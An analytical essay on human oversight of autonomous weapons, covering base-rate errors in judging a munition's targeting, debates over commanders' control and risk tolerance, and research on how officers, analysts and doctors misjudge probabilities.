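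Judging the answers takes specialists. They have to estimate the false-mark rate for this district rather than the test range, and say how far off the estimate might be. They also have to check whether the confidence scores are calibrated and adjust them for a different base rate, which requires data on what the scored objects really were. A statistician has to work out how much a set of trials proves when some failed or many used the same tractor. An engineer who knows the training data and the software versions has to find out which faults a whole fleet might share.

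Eichler and Thompson would put such people in the units, as officers or non-commissioned officers who know computer science and statistics. They call them "application translators" and compare them to the maintainers a pilot can consult about an aircraft.

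## Whether the overseer needs to do the arithmetic

A brigade commander with one of Eichler and Thompson's application translators on staff might never have to calculate a positive predictive value. Lawyers, philosophers and engineers disagree about whether that would be enough. Some would leave the numbers to specialists, and some would settle the hard questions long before the launch. Others want commanders who understand the software, and still others doubt that human judgment deserves the trust the law places in it. Much of this disagreement is about facts that someone could check.

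### Leaving the numbers to specialists

The case for a division of labour has four steps:

1. How likely the munition is to hit a launcher is a factual question, and specialists answer such questions better than commanders do.
2. How much harm a launcher is worth is a question of values, and the commander has the authority to answer it.
3. Specialists can answer their question without touching the commander's.
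4. The commander therefore needs only to receive the probability and weigh it.

Bombing and artillery are precedents for deciding whether to use a weapon with uncertain effects. Air forces measure accuracy by circular error probable, the radius of the circle in which half the bombs fall. Chapa (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, gives it as about 1,200 feet for American bombers in the Second World War and 25 feet for laser-guided bombs in Vietnam. In the 1940s, a 96 percent chance of two hits on one German power plant required 108 B-17s and 648 bombs. Presumably few commanders could have calculated those odds, but Chapa concludes that commanders can apply proportionality to weapons whose effects they know only as odds.

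Even here, the commander needs to know what a figure leaves out. A circular error probable of 10 metres doesn't show where the other half of the bombs will land, which may matter most to the people living nearby.

The third step is the weak one. Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) gave the classic version of what philosophers now call the argument from inductive risk. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain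 reaction, and whether they had ever consciously asked themselves that question.

Earlier philosophers tried to keep values out of the stage at which scientists justify their conclusions. Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that this proved impossible to do completely. Douglas is best known for extending the argument to earlier choices, such as how to classify ambiguous data.

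Both versions apply to the brigade's munition. Whoever set its threshold has already chosen a balance between missing launchers and killing tractor drivers. Whoever labelled the training images had to decide what to call a blurred shape that could have been either vehicle, and a habit of calling such shapes launchers would make the software more likely to mistake tractors for launchers.

An engineer might reply that specialists should report the probability and let the commander accept or reject the target. Rudner's answer was that a scientist who reports a probability of 59 percent has accepted the hypothesis that it is 59 percent, and has therefore judged the evidence good enough. This seems too quick, since the scientist could also report how uncertain the 59 percent is. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to fault Rudner's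 argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. An analyst who has to reduce a messy spread of estimates to "three launchers" for a commander is in much the same position. Another critic, Wavell, accepts Rudner's point for hypotheses that serve social or medical purposes and rejects it only for pure science. Setting a weapon's threshold is clearly an applied problem, so Wavell's objection doesn't cover it.

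Despite this objection, the division of labour mostly still works before the launch. The staff can report what share of the marked vehicles would be launchers and how uncertain that share is. After the launch there is nobody to report to, so the commander has to state in advance an acceptable trade-off ratio between launchers and tractors, which a specialist can convert into a threshold. The commander doesn't need to do the arithmetic but does need to know that the threshold reflects a moral choice. An army could test whether its commanders know this by asking them what ratio their weapon's threshold implies, then asking the engineers who set it the same question.

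### Deciding before the launch

In 1994 two American F-15 pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi aircraft over northern Iraq and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, uses the case in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) to argue that a human who decides under time pressure offers little protection. She would instead require two certifications. A senior official would certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. The weapon's makers and the armed forces would then have to prove that the weapon identifies and attacks such targets significantly better than people would in similar circumstances.

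Cummings judged that the Tomahawk cruise missile met this standard against well-mapped buildings, but that weapons relying on machine learning to find moving targets did not. She added that engineers did not know how to test such systems for errors. Under her scheme, certifiers would do the arithmetic so that the overseer would not have to, but she thought nobody could yet do it reliably for a weapon like the brigade's munition. The M85's record in Lebanon is also a reason for caution about relying on test-range certification in other conditions.

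Wood (2026), a philosopher, argues that commanders can control a weapon they cannot reach, because they choose the place, the hours, the type of target, the sensors that must agree and the confidence threshold. He imagines an anti-tank weapon that cannot tell tanks from bulldozers or farm machinery. Its users can keep it away from farms and building sites, or send it out at night, when farmers are at home but enemy tanks may still be out. Similarly, a soldier who throws a grenade into a building controls the grenade even though he cannot steer its fragments.

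Wood requires the person who launches the weapon to be competent, meaning able to foresee reasonably well what it will do. For a munition that is wrong about seven in ten of the objects it marks as targets, that foresight depends on the base rate, so someone still has to do the calculation and the commander has to understand the result. A person can also have control in Wood's sense and still make a terrible decision. Wood says that a man who fires blindly into the air has control of his rifle and is using it with gross negligence.

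Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes putting the whole decision in writing, modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatment they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. Commanders would work through simulated missions with lawyers, engineers and decision scientists, slowing down fast events and speeding up slow ones. They would then sign an advance control directive setting out what the weapon may do, in what conditions and at what risk. Even with these experts' help, Devitt lists probabilistic reasoning among the skills the commander needs and suggests testing for it.

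She acknowledges extensive evidence that advance care directives, the medical precedent, fail to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because decisions near the end of life change rapidly with the patient's condition. She replies that planners can restrict a machine to functions they can foresee, and that it will not change its mind about the agreement. Her reply helps with the machine, but conditions in the farming district can still change.

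Moving the judgment earlier is difficult mainly because the law requires each attack to be proportionate, and Devitt herself says commanders must determine this in the circumstances. A certificate issued in March cannot show how many people will be on the track in August, or how badly the army will need its supply road by then. Heller, in *The Concept of "The Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, responds that ordinary weapons have the same problem, since a cruise missile may fly for up to 15 minutes while civilians come and go.

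An army could measure the difference between 15 minutes and the munition's two hours by filming similar roads for a week and counting how often the number of people within the blast radius changes over each interval. If that number hardly changes at night, an order written that evening is almost as good as a judgment made on the spot. But filming cannot show how much destroying a launcher is worth that night, so certification cannot replace a decision by someone who knows the current state of the battle.

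### Educating the commander

Chapa, who works for the US Department of the Air Force, borrows two ways of judging an attack from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An attack may be proportionate on the evidence the commander had, or in view of what actually happened. Suppose a commander believes that plan A will kill ten civilians and plan B a hundred, and chooses A because ten deaths would be proportionate and a hundred would not. In fact, plan A kills a hundred and plan B would have killed ten. If the commander could not have known this, he or she is not to blame, but the attack was still disproportionate in view of what happened.

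Chapa argues that commanders who intend to obey the rule will choose less harmful attacks if they have better predictions. Little can improve a commander's evidence at the moment of decision, but the armed forces can improve it beforehand, so they have a duty to make the software easier to explain and to teach commanders how it works. Commanders can use laser-guided missiles without understanding optics, but Chapa thinks practice with an autonomous weapon is not enough. They also need some understanding of neural networks, the layered statistical models behind most image recognition, to anticipate when one will fail.

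An example from Schwarz's *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* supports him. A network trained to distinguish wolves from dogs relied on the background, because the wolves in its training pictures tended to stand on snow. An officer who knew about such failures might ask what was behind the launchers in the munition's training images, a question that practice at launching the munition would not suggest.

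It is unclear whether education has this effect on most officers. Heller cites a 1993 experiment in which experienced naval air-defence officers showed the same biases as trainees, including ignoring base rates. But experience is different from instruction, so the result does not show that a course aimed at this particular mistake would fail. Schwarz says that training and long practice with a system might overcome some of the human limitations she describes, but adds that the software needs frequent updates, so an operator's understanding of it may go out of date. And if engineers cannot predict when a network will misidentify something, as Cummings says, a short course is unlikely to enable a brigade commander to do it.

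Chapa's moral premise is hard to reject, but it supports whatever improves predictions most, and that may not be lessons on neural networks. A translator on the staff or a display that shows 4 launchers among 200 vehicles might help more. A trial could compare these options by giving each to a different group of officers, showing every group the same set of launches, including some that would fail because of unfamiliar conditions, and counting how many of those each group refuses.

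### Soldiers as they are

Heller thinks most critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealized soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and keeps fear and anger out of the decision. Real soldiers are tired, frightened and subject to dozens of documented biases. He argues that if a machine would obey the law of war more reliably than they do, insisting on human control will lead to more deaths.

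Most of the evidence in Trabucco and Heller's *Beyond the Ban* concerns mistaken identity. Friendly fire caused 24 percent of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War and accounted for 27 of the 35 American tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles destroyed. These figures show that people make serious mistakes in combat, but not that machines would make fewer. Trabucco and Heller accept this and call the comparison an empirical question that nobody has studied systematically. They propose breaking each legal rule into the mental tasks it requires. To spare a civilian lorry full of building supplies, for instance, an attacker must recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a lorry rather than a tank, and that it is civilian and not carrying ammunition. Researchers would then measure how well soldiers and machines perform each task now, estimate how much each could improve, and identify the situations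 in which one outperforms the other.

Such a study could settle a great deal about distinction but less about proportionality, because there is no set of correct answers for scoring the soldier's or the machine's proportionality judgments. It also matters which human the machine is compared with. The brigade's alternative to the munition may be a drone pilot looking at one vehicle on a screen, or no attack at all, rather than an exhausted rifleman.

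Heller's argument also depends on the overseer judging well. He concedes that the people who program and launch autonomous weapons have the usual human limits, but argues that they will make fewer mistakes because they decide before the fighting, with time for slow, deliberate thought. Time probably helps with fear and overload, but it is much less clear that it helps with base rates, which people can neglect just as easily at a desk. If officers given an hour and a quiet room still mistake a 95 percent detection rate for a 95 percent chance of hitting a launcher, Heller's case for moving the decision to the time of launch is much weaker.

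Schwarz doubts that time and good intentions are enough, because the technical setting wears down the overseer's judgment. She points out that operators are prone to automation bias, cannot see how the system reached its answer, and cannot deliberate as fast as it works. An operator may know a human commander's background and prejudices well enough to challenge a dubious order, but has no such knowledge of the software. Schwarz fears that officers who repeatedly approve the machine's suggestions will gradually lose the ability to make their own moral decisions.

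Wood shares some of this worry, but about software that recommends targets, which he thinks encourages people to hand over their judgment. He thinks an autonomous weapon, by contrast, makes its user think through the whole attack beforehand. This contrast only partly applies to the brigade's launch, because software may also have recommended the search area and predicted the success rate. A commander who approves both has handed over judgment to the software before the launch.

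Heller quotes Schwarz's account of automation bias to support his case against human control. They agree on much of the psychology but draw opposite conclusions from it, so further experiments on automation bias are unlikely to reconcile them. Schwarz believes that killing should still trouble the person who decides on it, even if a machine would be more accurate, and casualty counts cannot refute that belief. Researchers could, however, test her prediction about lost skills by giving officers the same difficult cases without software before and after a year of working with it.

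### Who may set the acceptable risk

Even a commander who understands the numbers perfectly should not necessarily choose the level of risk. Devitt would write the commander's own risk preferences into the directive, so two neighbouring brigades could launch the same munition with different tolerances for killing farmers. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, want an international forum to set tolerance levels for such weapons, with armed forces, civilian populations and humanitarian organisations among the relevant parties. They acknowledge that it is hard to say who belongs to the community whose tolerance counts. The people of the farming district, who bear most of the risk, would have at best a distant representative.

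Blanchard and colleagues combine the size of a risk with the community's willingness to accept it. They illustrate the size of a risk with a grid of severity against likelihood, in which serious harm counts as "negligible" if its probability is below 20 percent and "extreme" if its probability is between 60 and 80 percent. If a wrongful strike is a serious harm and has a 1 percent chance per launch, the risk of a single launch is negligible, but a hundred independent launches of the same weapon carry an extreme risk, because the chance of at least one wrongful strike is 63 percent. Blanchard and colleagues present the grid as a starting point and recommend treating a risk as higher when the evidence behind it is weak, but any forum that used the grid would first have to decide whether to rate launches or campaigns.

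A workable compromise would resemble how armed forces already handle collateral damage estimates, which determine how senior an officer must be to approve a strike. A higher authority would set the maximum risk for the campaign, and the commander could lower that limit but not raise it. Evidence can show whether a weapon stays under the limit, but who has the right to set it is a political question.

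### Whether lives and military advantage share a scale

The break-even rule requires benefit and harm to be measured in the same units. Heller doubts that this is always possible, and borrows an example in which a commander must weigh the loss of vital civilian infrastructure against the destruction of one tank and its four soldiers. He also describes a proposal by the legal scholar Elliot Winter to measure both in deaths and injuries. The military gain would be the number the attack will prevent, which the commander would compare with the number it will cause.

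Suppose a launcher would kill five soldiers on the supply road if the brigade left it alone, and destroying it is likely to kill two farm workers nearby. Winter's method compares five with two. But the estimate of five depends on how long the launcher would otherwise survive, and a staff officer who expects a month instead of a week might say twenty. The comparison also makes the moral assumption that a soldier's life and a farm worker's count equally. Chapa quotes the legal philosopher Adil Haque, who says commanders constantly predict the harm their attacks will prevent, impractical as that may seem. Those predictions are not necessarily accurate.

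Blanchard and colleagues offer a formula that multiplies the damage to a protected principle, such as distinction, by the principle's general importance, and divides the result by the same product for the competing military interest. A high ratio favours protecting the principle. They decline to put in any numbers, because there is no consensus and any choice could look arbitrary. They add in a footnote that when some principles are incommensurable, meaning they share no common measure, their general importance often cannot be inferred, and the concrete circumstances then have to count for more.

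Some decisions don't require a formula that puts military gain and civilian harm on a common scale. If searching half the district would find the same launchers and endanger fewer farmers, the smaller search is better however the overseer weighs launchers against farmers. Blanchard and colleagues mention this kind of comparison, which economists call Pareto superiority, as a way to reason about proportionality without such a formula. An overseer can use it to rule out bad versions of an attack, but not to decide whether the best remaining version is worth launching.

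For that decision the commander needs at least a rough rate. The law forbids only "excessive" harm, so a commander can often judge extreme cases confidently without a precise figure. In less extreme cases, every approval or refusal still implies a limit on what the commander thinks a launcher is worth. Researchers can work out those limits from a series of decisions, but not which rate is correct. If a commander's implied rate changes tenfold between two descriptions of the same launch, the commander's judgments are inconsistent, and better probabilities will not fix that.

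## Experiments on how officers and officials judge probabilities

Before a brigade commander can weigh a probability, someone has to estimate it. An analyst judges how many launchers the farming district hides, and the commander judges how far to believe the analyst. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), the largest study of how well such people estimate probabilities, surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were students at the US National War College, the NATO Defense College, the Canadian Forces College or the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School. Officers who reach the rank of colonel normally have to complete such a course, so the 73 percent who were serving military come from the same pool as brigade commanders. In most classes more than nine in ten students took part, so the sample is not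 limited to people who like statistics.

Between 2015 and 2023, each participant assigned a probability to 30 to 40 statements, which produced 63,130 judgments in all. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. A few were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

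### How often "90 percent" was right

Friedman checked calibration by grouping the numeric answers by stated probability and counting how many statements in each group were true. Of the statements to which officials gave an 80 percent chance of being true, 55 percent were true, compared with 57 percent of those given a 90 percent chance and 62 percent of those given a 95 percent chance. When officials answered 0 or 100 percent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

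Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, did much better. Events they considered 95 percent likely happened about 85 percent of the time. Members of the public took one War College class's survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and were about as overconfident as the officials.

If the true chance of success is 57 percent, the break-even rule allows a launch only if a mistake would be at most 1.3 times as bad as a success is good. An overseer who believed the chance was 90 percent would accept a mistake nearly seven times as bad as the rule allows.

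Friedman also gave each official a Brier score, which measures accuracy. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one), so lower is better. Saying 75 percent scores 0.0625 if the statement is true and 0.5625 if it is false. Someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.250, and someone who picks probabilities at random scores about 0.335 on average.

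The officials' average score was 0.280. Sixty-eight percent of them would have done better by answering 50 percent every time, and 16 percent did worse than random answers would on average. The officials had some knowledge, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out its benefit. Ninety-six percent would have improved their score by moving every answer closer to 50 percent.

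The pattern appeared in all nineteen classes, among soldiers and civilians, and among Americans and non-Americans. It also appeared when Friedman had some officials answer in the verbal terms that American intelligence agencies use. 32 percent of the statements these officials called "almost certain" were false.

### A lean towards yes

The officials were more overconfident about statements they thought were probably true than about those they thought were probably false. Statements they rated at 90 percent were true 33 points less often than they thought, while statements they rated at 10 percent were true 22 points more often. They seemed more likely to believe a false statement than to disbelieve a true one. Friedman's phrasing of the statements could have caused this, so he ran an experiment to check. Half the participants estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians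 than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two groups' average estimates should add up to about 100 percent. Across 280 such questions, the sum averaged 110 percent, and it exceeded 100 percent for 244 of them.

Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement might be true than how it might be false, or that they tend to agree with whatever someone puts to them. In either case, an analyst whom the staff ask about a vehicle under some trees tends to give a higher probability that it is a launcher when the question is "Is it a launcher?" than the same analyst's answer to "Is it a farm vehicle?" would imply. This error of ten points spread over two questions is much smaller than the general overconfidence, but it biases the judgement towards attacking whenever the question names the target.

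Friedman recommends estimating the probabilities of several possibilities side by side. In 2002 American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium. The tubes were actually for rockets, and Friedman thinks that asking only about a nuclear programme may have made the error worse. The brigade's analysts could divide 100 percent between launcher, tractor and grain lorry.

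### Two minutes of training

In some classes, Friedman randomly assigned 689 people to read a short text before the survey. It said that earlier participants had been overconfident, showed a graph of their results, and explained that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. People spent an average of two minutes on it. Their mean Brier score was 0.274, better than the 0.291 of the 643 people who had not read it. The difference is a quarter of a standard deviation, which measures how much scores typically vary among officials.

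That is a good result for two minutes of reading, but the group that read the text still did worse on average than if they had answered 50 percent to everything. They were also not noticeably better at telling true statements from false ones. Their answers averaged 23 points away from 50 percent, compared with 28 without the text, and Friedman attributes 91 percent of the improvement to this extra caution. Each person took only one survey, so it is unknown whether the effect would last a week. Friedman adds that officers in a classroom may be unusually open to correction.

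He also acknowledges that the surveys measure intuition. People put less effort into a questionnaire than into a real decision, which usually involves a staff. He thinks intuition still matters because first impressions anchor later analysis and tactical decisions often leave no time for anything else. When the brigade has two hours to plan a launch, an analyst has time to count the vehicles properly, but a second analyst may not have time to challenge the count.

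### The Canadian analysts who were too cautious

Results can be very different when a staff has time. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts from real intelligence reports, made by fifteen Canadian government analysts about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts had attached a number to each forecast, such as 9 in 10, and outside experts later determined what had happened.

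The analysts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases, and their mean Brier score was 0.074. Their miscalibration came mainly from underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes rounded the best-fitting correction to the analysts' own scale, so that it changed forecasts of 75 percent to 90 percent and forecasts of 90 percent to 100 percent. It cut the average calibration error from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

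The Canadians' score of 0.074 is not directly comparable with the 0.280 in Friedman's study, because the Canadians chose what to forecast and covered regions they specialised in, whereas Friedman's officials had to answer whatever he asked. Mandel and Barnes also left out about a fifth of the numeric forecasts because the outcome was ambiguous, although counting those as partly right raised the score only to 0.090.

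Easy questions don't seem to explain the Canadians' results. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones, but the Canadians were more underconfident on the harder forecasts and on those that mattered more to policy. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 2,013 further forecasts that analysts had expressed in words. It again found very good calibration with some underconfidence, and no evidence that easy topics explained the analysts' skill.

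The unit's way of working is a better explanation. A manager reviewed every forecast, and the analysts consulted colleagues and other officials, knowing they would have to defend their conclusions to sceptical readers. Mandel and Barnes describe the result as a product of the organisation. Friedman accepts that this kind of process may reduce individual overconfidence and even overcorrect it, but he points out that groups of like-minded people can also make it worse. Other intelligence records are mixed. He cites a study of 199 American judgments about nuclear proliferation that were very overconfident at first and improved over time, and another of 99 American forecasts that were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others.

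This complicates the case for training. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, a 2018 article, criticizes intelligence agencies for constantly warning their analysts about overconfidence and almost never about underconfidence. If Friedman's two-minute text had had the same effect on the Canadian analysts as on his officers, it would have made their forecasts worse. An army therefore needs to find out which way its own staff err before trying to correct them. Too much caution can also harm people, because a brigade that rates a good target at 60 percent instead of 85 may leave a launcher free to fire on the supply road.

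### Reading numbers and producing them

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30 percent, but their report to President Kennedy said the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this as encouragement. The general who wrote the report had expected readers to understand it as "not too good", as Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*.

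Many intelligence agencies still prefer to express probabilities in words, partly because they fear that numbers look more scientific than they are and will embolden readers. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this fear in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017) on 407 national security officials, most of them American officers at or just below the rank of colonel. At the National War College, 208 of them read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to aid local forces against insurgents. Half saw the odds in words and half in percentages. In one version of the rescue, the hostages were "likely" (or 65 percent likely) to be in the building, and soldiers were "very likely" (or 80 percent likely) to get them out alive if they were there. There was an even chance of American casualties and a 35 percent chance of harming civilians. The officials then rated, on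 seven-point scales, how strongly they supported the action and how strongly they preferred to wait for more information.

Officials were more cautious when probabilities were given as numbers. At a second military college, 199 officials who saw only this version of the rescue rated their support at 5.33 on average with words and 4.52 with numbers. Their willingness to wait rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Among 1,458 members of the public who saw all three scenarios, numbers also reduced support, by 0.45 points overall.

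The effect on officers is less general than it appears from these figures. In the War College group, support fell by only 0.10 points across all three scenarios, which could easily be chance. For the drone strike, the scenario closest to a weapon launch, it fell by 0.08. Support in that group fell clearly only for the version of the rescue that the second college also saw. There is therefore good evidence that percentages do not make officers more willing to support action, but weaker evidence that they make officers less willing.

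Friedman and colleagues do not know whether the caution came from thinking harder about the risk or from distrust of numbers. One possible explanation is that only the numbers let readers work out the overall chance of success. In the rescue scenario, "likely" followed by "very likely" sounds promising, but 65 percent of 80 percent is 52 percent, so the mission had little better than an even chance of saving anyone. Doctors tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all go right, according to *Analysis of Physicians’ Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome*, which suggests that many may not know they have to multiply the probabilities. A munition likewise has to find the launcher, recognise it and destroy it, so a briefing that calls each step "very likely" can hide a poor overall chance.

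In the second part of the study, the War College officials estimated probabilities themselves, on 35 questions about world affairs. Half answered in percentages and half chose from seven verbal terms. Those who used percentages gave extreme answers more often, and their Brier scores were 14 percent worse. Converting the words into numbers for scoring involves some guesswork, but other conversion methods still left a gap of 6 to 11 percent. Without the weakest quarter of the group, the gap shrank to 5 percent, and among the better-scoring half there was no significant difference.

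In the brigade, these two tasks fall to different people. The overconfidence result applies to the analyst, who has to estimate the number of launchers. The commander who receives the estimate is in the position of the officials reading about the rescue. It makes sense for the staff to give the commander numbers if someone has checked how often that staff's numbers turn out right.

### A probability and the confidence behind it

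Two reports can both give a 60 percent chance that a vehicle is a launcher, even though one estimate is based on hundreds of trials in the same district and the other on an analyst's hunch. Intelligence agencies try to convey this difference with a separate label of low, moderate or high confidence. The label describes a person's confidence in an estimate and is unrelated to a weapon's confidence score.

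In 2007 the head of the CIA told President Bush that a building in the Syrian desert was certainly part of a nuclear weapons programme, but that he had low confidence in this judgment because nobody had found the programme's other parts. Bush decided not to strike. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser use the case to show that a probability estimate can be high even when the evidence behind it is weak. They divide confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the amount of reasonable disagreement, and how much the estimate might change with further study.

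To see whether officials respond to these distinctions, they gave three more scenarios to 223 officials studying at the National War College. One was a drone strike on a man who might be a senior terrorist. They varied the probability by 15 points, for example from 60 to 75 percent in a hostage case. They separately varied whether the analysts had much reliable evidence, whether they disagreed, and whether more investigation could change their view. The officials had no instruction in what these terms meant, yet each of the four changes affected their answers. Support for acting depended on the probability, the disagreement, and whether more investigation could change the analysts' view. The effect of reliable evidence on support just missed statistical significance.

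The officials were most willing to wait when waiting might change the estimate, which is consistent with calculations of the value of a closer look. They were less consistent when the analysts said that further investigation would probably change nothing. Their willingness to wait then averaged 4.31 out of 7 if the analysts agreed and 5.01 if they disagreed. Friedman and Zeckhauser regard being more willing to wait when analysts disagree as a sensible rule of thumb. But if more study will not settle the disagreement, waiting gains little and the launcher may move.

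The experiment cannot show how many officers would approve a real strike. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that a survey leaves out most of the pressures of a real decision and is most useful for showing how answers shift when one detail changes. For a launch, that detail might be a note in the briefing that the false-mark rate comes from 60 tractors on a desert range. The results suggest that officers would take such a note into account if the staff included it.

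### What doctors do with a base rate

None of these experiments tested the calculation the brigade's launch depends on, in which a marked vehicle had a 28 percent chance of being a launcher despite a 95 percent detection rate. No published study appears to have given officers such a problem involving a weapon. The closest evidence comes from doctors, who are also educated, make life-and-death decisions, and mostly have little statistical training.

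NEJM's *“Numbers Traps” in Clinical Practice* reproduces a question that Ward Casscells and colleagues put to 60 students and doctors at Harvard's medical school and its hospitals in 1978. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it has a false positive rate of 5 percent. What is the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease? Assuming the test never misses a case, one ill person and about 50 healthy people in every 1,000 test positive, so the answer is about 2 percent. Eleven of the 60 got it right, and the most common answer was 95 percent.

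David Eddy reported a similar result in 1982 for breast cancer screening. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* gives a version of his problem in which 1 percent of women have cancer and the test detects 80 percent of cancers but gives a false alarm for 9.6 percent of healthy women. A woman who tests positive then has a 7.8 percent chance of having cancer. According to *Explaining computation of predictive values*, 95 out of 100 physicians estimated the chance at 70 to 80 percent. Eddy's sample was informal, so the exact count deserves little weight, but later studies have repeatedly confirmed that people find such problems difficult.

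Researchers repeated the Harvard question in 2014 with participants who included 24 senior doctors and 26 residents, and fewer than a quarter answered correctly, according to Sinai EM, a teaching site for emergency doctors. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, a 2023 survey, cites earlier work in which only 10 percent of clinicians solved such problems when the information came as percentages. Many of those clinicians gave the test's detection rate as the answer. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* cites a meta-analysis in which 76 percent of participants, including lay people, doctors and medical students, got the calculation wrong.

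A commander who made the doctors' most common mistake would believe that 95 percent of the munition's dives would hit launchers, when only about 30 percent would. There is no obvious reason to expect officers to do better than doctors, who see test results every day. Experience with gunnery tables is little help, because officers use them to predict where shells fall, not to identify the target.

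A doctor's mistake is often easier to correct, because a positive screening test normally leads to a second test before anyone operates, while the munition dives on its first positive result. However, the doctors had to calculate the probability themselves, whereas a competent staff would give the commander the 28 percent figure. The danger is greatest when a manufacturer's brochure or a trial report gives the detection rate and nobody on the staff converts it into such a figure.

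### Whether statisticians do better

A statistician should be able to answer the Harvard question easily, because it has a textbook solution. No published experiment appears to compare statisticians and officers directly on base rates or on the kind of judgment Friedman tested. Indirect evidence suggests that statistical training helps much more with calculation than with intuition.

In a 1971 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a survey of 84 researchers at professional meetings, many of them in mathematical psychology. They asked the researchers to suppose that an experiment on 20 people had given a statistically significant result, and to estimate the chance that a repeat with 10 people would too. The typical answer was 85 percent, when a reasonable estimate was slightly under 50. The researchers knew how to work it out, but answered from intuition and put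 far too much faith in a small sample. A statistician who glanced at the munition's record on 60 tractors might make the same mistake.

The scientists who lead clinical trials also work with statistics, but they are poor at forecasting their own trials. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, they put the chance of a trial finishing on time at 72 percent on average, but only 13 percent did. They were better at predicting whether the treatment would achieve its main goal, but their Brier score was still 0.25, no better than answering 50 percent every time. Wishful thinking about their own projects probably explains part of this, and a commander judging his or her own plan of attack could be overoptimistic for the same reason.

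Skill with numbers made little difference to how well the officials judged world affairs. Friedman and colleagues gave participants a short numeracy test, scored on a four-point scale. Among members of the public, each step up the scale was associated with a Brier score 0.004 better. The effect was about as small among the War College officials, and it was not statistically significant. Friedman's two minutes of reading improved scores by 0.017, though on different questions.

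Friedman, Baker and colleagues found similar evidence in 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. They rounded the forecasts to coarser categories and measured how much accuracy each forecaster lost. A forecaster who loses accuracy must have been making real distinctions, for example between 70 and 80 percent. An hour of training in probability, work in a team and practice predicted who could do this, but numeracy and education did not. However, the analysis controlled for each forecaster's overall accuracy, so numerate people could still be more accurate overall. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, which drew on 743 participants in a forecasting tournament, found that cognitive ability, political knowledge, open-mindedness, training in probability and teamwork all predicted accuracy.

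Weather forecasters are among the best-calibrated professionals. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, a study of predictions about the COVID-19 pandemic, links differences in calibration to how often people find out whether they were right. A forecaster who says there is a 70 percent chance of rain knows by the next evening whether it rained, and makes hundreds of such forecasts a year. The students in Friedman's classes told him they had never had their own judgments scored before. A commander who launches a munition over a district that nobody can observe may never learn what it hit.

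## Experiments on weighing civilian harm against military gain

A commander with a perfectly accurate forecast of a launch's effects still has to decide how many civilian deaths the target is worth. In *Unreliable protection* (2020), Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested whether trained people agree on this. They questioned 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. The officers had served 17 years on average, and about six in ten had combat experience. A Hebrew report on the same experiment, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel's *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (2019), contains the full scenarios and tables.

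### How many deaths a headquarters is worth

Each participant read about two possible attacks in the same war. Country B has invaded country A without justification, and after two weeks of heavy losses A has slowed the invasion but not reversed it. In one attack, the target is B's general headquarters, which stands beside a densely populated area. Bombing it would considerably damage B's ability to run the war, A has no other way to achieve this with less harm, and the opportunity will probably be gone tomorrow. In the other attack, the target is a small air base, one of three that B uses, with tactical rather than strategic value.

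Participants first said whether the headquarters was a legitimate target, and 97 percent of officers said it was. Participants who agreed could then answer that the attack was permissible only if it endangered no civilians, almost regardless of how many civilians it killed, or up to a number of civilian deaths that they had to name. They could also say that they had no reasoned answer. Academics and officers chose the two extreme answers less often than the public, whose answers were spread fairly evenly.

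The table shows the highest number of civilian deaths each participant would accept, among those who named a number. The middle half leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the answers.

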